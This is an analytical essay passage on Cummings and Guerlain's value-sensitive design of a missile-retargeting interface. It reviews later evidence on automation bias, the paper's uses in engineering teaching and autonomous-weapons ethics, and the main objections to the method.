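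These results partly answer the objection that Cummings and Guerlain tested only students, but the evidence on experts is mixed. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four used experts on tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found the bias under similar conditions found much weaker evidence of it. Many of the other studies used paid online workers who had little reason to check the answers. Effort also seems to matter, since participants in a 2,784-person experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* corrected fewer of an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra work.

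A clinical trial also gives some grounds for doubt. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were adopting a chatbot's assessments and found no detectable change in their clinical notes. This is reassuring about everyday use, but it doesn't show how the doctors would have responded to a wrong assessment.

The study by Kahn and colleagues comes closest to the missile operator's situation. They asked 236 West Point cadets to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, then gave them advice and let them change their answers. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When an AI gave wrong advice on the easier trials, they estimated from a statistical model that cadets had an 8.3% chance of following it, compared with 18.2% for the public. Military training may explain the difference,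 though the researchers surveyed the public three years earlier and can't isolate the cause.

Two of their other findings complicate Cummings's argument. Cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from a human analyst as after advice from an AI (6.1% and 6.5%), so some apparent deference to computers may be ordinary deference to advice. In both groups, people also rejected correct AI advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. According to Kahn and colleagues, the crew of the *Vincennes* also rejected correct output from their combat system. A screen without recommendations keeps operators from following wrong advice, but it also denies them advice that might have been right.

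The cadets had to commit to a decision before seeing any advice, which may have helped them resist it. Cummings and Guerlain didn't test having the operator choose a missile before seeing the computer's ranking. This would lose some of the speed, but it could keep the operator thinking without discarding the advice.

Their own compromise has some recent support. In *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), 1,600 people played a game about controlling wildfires. For some players, an AI cut down the available moves and the player chose from the rest. Players with this help did about 30% better than those without it, and over 2% better than the AI alone. But the AI was much better than unaided players, and it selected promising moves. The missile filter only removes impossible ones, so it would help the operator less.

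Overall, the newer evidence supports Cummings's warning that people will accept bad advice they could have rejected. It gives less support to withholding advice altogether, because good advice often helps. Whether an aid should give advice depends on how often it is wrong.

### What ethics added to the design

Cummings and Guerlain justify their design by citing gaps in the algorithm, loss of awareness and wrong answers, with no explicit appeal to ethics. An engineer who had never heard of value-sensitive design could have designed the same screen for the same reasons.

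Cummings answers in her article on accountability that the most effective level of automation "may not be the most ethical". A recommendation might improve performance and still weaken the operator's sense of responsibility. On the missile screen, however, performance and responsibility favour the same design, so the case can't show that ethics made a difference. They would favour different designs if someone built an aid that chose missiles better than people do. But then it is hard to see why an operator's sense of responsibility should outweigh the lives that better choices might save.

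Choosing how to measure performance is partly an ethical decision. In the experiment, the recommendations clearly increased speed, but the evidence that they harmed accuracy was uncertain. A designer who cared most about speed could have kept them. Cummings and Guerlain removed them, and said that such caution may be especially appropriate for "a weapon control interface". They were judging how much risk to impose on other people while the evidence was poor. Skitka's overall score counts every mistake equally, which a weapons designer can't do because some mistakes kill people who had no say in the design.

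Bringing ethics in this way could have changed more than the level of automation. Cummings and Guerlain don't mention civilians in their description of the matrix. But their sample targets included a bridge and a factory, and an operator who diverts a missile from one of them also decides, perhaps unknowingly, which people will be spared.

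## How the paper has been used and criticised since 2006

Cummings is one of the few researchers who have taken value-sensitive design from a list of values to a technology. Winkler and Spiekermann (2018), in *Twenty years of value sensitive design*, collected the literature on the method from 1996 to 2016 and were able to read 219 papers. Of these, 106 belonged to related fields and used none of the method's three investigations. Another 63 only defined values, 22 dealt with individual techniques, and 11 proposed extensions. In the remaining 17, researchers developed a technology using all three investigations. Cummings's missile screen is the only weapon system among them. The others include a transit aid for blind people and a system for parents to monitor their teenagers.

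Winkler and Spiekermann criticise how most of these 17 teams worked. Only four reported going back to an earlier investigation after a later one. By their account, Cummings went from conceptual to technical to empirical work and did not report going back. They advise a team with time for only one pass to study people before designing anything. In the missile project, this would have meant asking naval officers what mattered to them before anyone drew a matrix.

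After testing recommendations on students, Cummings and Guerlain left them out of their next prototype, which is arguably a return from empirical to technical work. But they had measured speed and accuracy, so their results could hardly have changed anyone's view of which values were at stake. Friedman's group, by contrast, revised its account of consent after its browser tests.

Winkler and Spiekermann also complain that newcomers to the method get too little guidance. Researchers are still working on this. In 2026 Heuer and Cociancig published an article in the same journal as Cummings's paper, on a clearer process for value-sensitive AI. They want to give researchers and practitioners clear guidance, according to *Designing Value Sensitive AI*, a summary from the German research institute CAIS. Engineers who turn to the method for the formal approach that Cummings found missing in 2006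 may therefore find less of a procedure than they expect.

Later authors have drawn on her paper in two fields in particular, engineering education and the study of autonomous weapons.

### In the classroom

In *Teaching responsible engineering and design through value-sensitive design*, Gammon, Zolyomi and colleagues (2024) name Cummings among those who had already noticed the method's potential for teaching. They also cite her when they recommend it as a formal way for students to learn ethics by doing design work. Their main change is to recommend partial investigations built around examples, because they think most courses can't fit in all three full investigations.

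The empirical part is the hardest to teach because students rarely have access to real stakeholders or a product in use. Teachers at the authors' universities have instead used online testimonials about healthcare technology or Amazon reviews of voice assistants. These are practical substitutes, but a product review usually comes from someone who chose to buy the product. A visitor whom the voice assistant records is an indirect stakeholder and is unlikely to leave one.

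The chapter's most useful technique for engineers may be the values hierarchy, which the philosopher Ibo van de Poel introduced. Students start with a value, work out norms that would serve it, and turn each norm into design requirements. Gammon and colleagues apply it to Friedman's video "window" for offices without a view. The value of productivity leads to a norm of providing fresh air, which leads to a requirement that the window open, and a plasma screen can't meet that requirement.

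The same exercise would work for the missile screen, and writing down the requirements would help a student see where they conflict. Concern for civilian life leads to a norm against attacking on old information, so the screen should show the age of each report. The operator must also protect their own side, which leads to a norm of acting before the target moves, so the screen should require as few steps as possible.

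Gammon and colleagues want teachers to assess students' attitudes and how they make decisions, as well as what they know, but admit that this is hard to measure. They suggest reflective reports, feedback from other students, and videos in which students explain how their views have changed. Students can learn to produce the reflections expected of them, as they can whenever opinions are assessed.

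Their evidence that the method works in class is their experience of teaching in the United States and Europe. They report rich discussions and say that students often come to see technologies in new ways, but they give no test results or comparison with students taught differently. A department could easily make that comparison by giving two classes the same design brief, teaching the method to only one, and counting the affected groups and conflicts that each class identifies.

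Even a good result wouldn't show that graduates use the method at work. Gammon and colleagues warn that a new engineer may lack the standing to introduce it, particularly at a company that sees time spent on values as a threat to profit. They recommend role-play and practice in finding allies. Their warning exposes a gap in Cummings's diagnosis, since an engineer who has a formal approach may still have no authority to use it.

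### From a supervised missile to autonomous weapons

In *Modeling the moral user* (2009), Asaro discusses the ethics of designing autonomous lethal robots. He argues that the design of any safety-critical system that relies on human decisions, including any remotely operated weapon, has significant implications for its users' ethical decisions. This extends Cummings's concern from a single interface to a whole class of weapons. In 2020, researchers studying the debate over lethal autonomous weapons linked Asaro's approach to Cummings's work on automation bias and to her missile study. They used only the conceptual investigation from value-sensitive design, and they used it to analyse the values of people arguing about human control rather than to design a weapon.

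A later doctoral thesis on autonomous weapons cites Cummings for the idea that value-sensitive design can be a roadmap for engineers and students. Its scenario is far removed from the missile she discussed. An armed drone guards soldiers who are clearing explosives from a road. The drone's software can recognise faces, weapons and explosives, and has several programmed options for attacking a threat. The drone detects movement behind a large rock 300 metres from the soldiers.

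Boshuijzen-van Burken credits Verdiesen (2017) with first suggesting value-sensitive design for autonomous weapons and doesn't cite Cummings. The omission is defensible under the Red Cross definition she adopts, which requires autonomy in the "critical functions" of selecting and attacking targets. The Tactical Tomahawk steers itself, but a person still assigns its target. In the drone scenario, software could decide whether to attack. Asaro is harder to leave out, since he was writing about lethal robots eight years before Verdiesen. If the 2020 researchers are right that he used value-sensitive design, he has a better claim than Verdiesen to be first.

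On the missile screen, values enter through what the operator sees and how much the computer recommends. In an autonomous weapon, as Boshuijzen-van Burken points out, they also enter through the choice of sensors and the thresholds in the software, so a designer has to examine those too. With a lower threshold for calling something a threat, the drone will miss fewer attackers but fire on more shepherds. The designer makes this trade-off in advance, and no operator weighs it before the drone fires. The moral buffer would then matter most for designers and commanders, who are even further from the victim than a missile operator.

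The difference between the two kinds of weapon is less clear in practice. Boshuijzen-van Burken describes research on F-16 pilots, who attack targets that other people have found and analysed. The pilots have to trust that each target is lawful. The missile operator, who receives targets over a data link, is in much the same position. A person can control the last step without having made the important judgment.

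Boshuijzen-van Burken also found that academics write most of the literature on value-sensitive design and usually stop before the technical step. She found no account of anyone taking an autonomous system through all three parts of the method. Winkler and Spiekermann's count supports her on the method in general. Cummings's case includes the technical step, so designers of autonomous weapons could learn more from it than its absence from the primer suggests, even though the missile isn't autonomous.

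### Asking the public

Research on autonomous weapons has gone further than Cummings in asking people what they value. Verdiesen and colleagues surveyed Dutch military personnel and civilians about a scenario in which a fast car carrying weapons approaches from behind a mountain range. Boshuijzen-van Burken objects that the scenario may remind a soldier of real danger but seem remote to most Dutch civilians. If so, differences between the groups may reflect the scenario as much as their values. She also notes that some of the "values" the survey identified, such as blame and anxiety, aren't really values.

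A 2023 survey avoided some of these problems by making 1,980 Australians choose how to spend a limited budget on improving two autonomous systems, a minesweeping submarine and a drone that drops bombs. For the drone, 40% paid for video recordings of bombings, 39% for an emergency communication system and 32% for extra battery power, but only 28% for human-assisted decisions. The results show that many people would give up some human control for other things, which a simple question about killer robots can't reveal. But the figures depend on the prices, so they don't show that most people are indifferent to human control.

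The researchers had included video recordings to promote accountability, but participants rarely gave that as a reason for wanting them. More often, they wanted to settle disputes about what had happened or to improve the drone. Cummings similarly assumes that a design that leaves the choice to operators will protect their sense of responsibility. The students in the missile experiment weren't asked how responsible they felt, so she couldn't tell whether the design worked as intended.

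By 2020, Cummings had argued that automated systems can have advantages over people in carrying out attacks, because people make mistakes under the stress of combat. Here she emphasised human error, whereas in 2006 she was worried about operators who no longer feel accountable. The two views are compatible, but they could lead to different advice about a drone that identified targets better than its operator.

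### What people value and what is right

In 2011 the philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits published five objections to value-sensitive design, also in *Science and Engineering Ethics*. One is that the method has no clear procedure for identifying stakeholders. Winkler and Spiekermann found that only three of the 17 projects they reviewed described a specific or repeatable way of doing so, and Cummings's was not one of the three. For the missile, a designer might list only the people near the target, but if the target is a bridge, people many miles away may depend on it to reach a hospital.

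Manders-Huits also finds it unclear how empirical results are supposed to combine with conceptual work. The missile study illustrates the problem, since it produced decision times and error rates while Cummings's ethical concern was responsibility. An operator who accepts a wrong recommendation may have stopped taking responsibility, or may have misread the situation. Value-sensitive design doesn't give the designer a way to decide between these interpretations.

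Another criticism is that the method leaves "value" too vague. Friedman's broad definition covers both an officer's wish for a faster screen and a civilian's wish to stay alive. Focusing on ethically important values helps, but someone still has to decide which values those are.

One objection is that designers may slide from what people value to what is right. If every naval officer in a survey preferred the faster screen, that would establish only their preference. Cummings largely avoids this mistake because she draws on the laws of war rather than an opinion poll. As a result, however, readers learn little from her case about what any stakeholder values.

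The most serious of the five objections, at least for a weapon, is that the method has no ethical theory for making trade-offs. Suppose a confirmation step would prevent one wrongful strike in every 200 but let one anti-aircraft launcher in every 50 escape. The wrongful strike might kill bystanders, and the launcher might shoot down a friendly crew. A utilitarian would estimate the deaths with and without the step and choose the option with fewer. Someone who thinks it worse to kill bystanders than to fail to protect soldiers might keep the step even if more people died overall.

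Friedman's advice to look first for a design that avoids the conflict doesn't help when no such design exists. Other projects haven't solved this problem either. Of the 17 projects Winkler and Spiekermann reviewed, seven recognised possible conflicts between values, and only one offered a structured way of dealing with them.

Jacobs and Huldtgren (2018) accept much of this criticism and conclude that designers should add an explicit ethical commitment to the method. Without one, they argue, a team can't distinguish moral values from mere preferences. As Boshuijzen-van Burken explains, the result could be a technology that suits most stakeholders but severely harms a minority. With the missile, the danger comes more from unequal influence than from numbers, because the navy commissions the screen and the people under the flight path don't. Jacobs and Huldtgren think a team from different backgrounds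 needs to agree on practical principles, but they don't expect everyone to share a complete moral philosophy.

The laws of war seem to be the kind of principles they want. States with very different philosophies have accepted them, and they override preferences: targeting civilians is unlawful even if many officers would prefer to do it. Umbrello and colleagues apply this standard to autonomous weapons, calling a weapon ethical if it functions according to the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Boshuijzen-van Burken considers this an important minimum but not enough. She doubts that programmers can easily turn such rules into software, and points out that a weapon's sensors and thresholds involve ethical choices whatever legal rules it follows.

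The laws of war supply only part of the missing standard for the missile. They don't specify how many civilian deaths a given military advantage can justify, so the confirmation-step problem remains. They also barely address moral buffers, so a screen with a cartoon dog could meet every legal requirement and still make killing feel like a game.

The Martens clause of 1899 protects civilians under "the principles of humanity and dictates of public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Some opponents of fully autonomous weapons argue that public opposition shows these weapons violate the clause. But public opinion is divided. In the Australian survey, 54% supported autonomous systems that can select and attack targets and 33% opposed them, while an earlier poll across 26 countries found 61% opposed to lethal autonomous weapons. Relying on such figures is also open to Manders-Huits's objection,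 because a majority can be wrong. The clause is a reason for designers to consider public opinion, but they still have to make the decision themselves.

The people who live near possible targets had no say in the missile study. The method requires designers to consider indirect stakeholders but gives them no power over the result. Jacobs, Kurtz and colleagues discuss this problem in *Value Sensitive Design and power in socio-technical ecosystems* (2021). Gammon and colleagues see the same weakness in Friedman's office-window project, whose researchers asked passers-by on a university campus about privacy. They therefore probably missed people from the communities that the authorities watch most closely.

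A design team could still interview survivors of earlier strikes, or aid workers who have treated them. Secrecy is an obstacle, and Boshuijzen-van Burken suggests discussing hypothetical cases or meeting each group of stakeholders separately to keep classified information from spreading. Survivors wouldn't need to see the real screen to say what they would want an operator to know before choosing a target. They might well ask for something no naval officer or engineering student had thought of, such as a warning that a market opens beside the bridge on Fridays.
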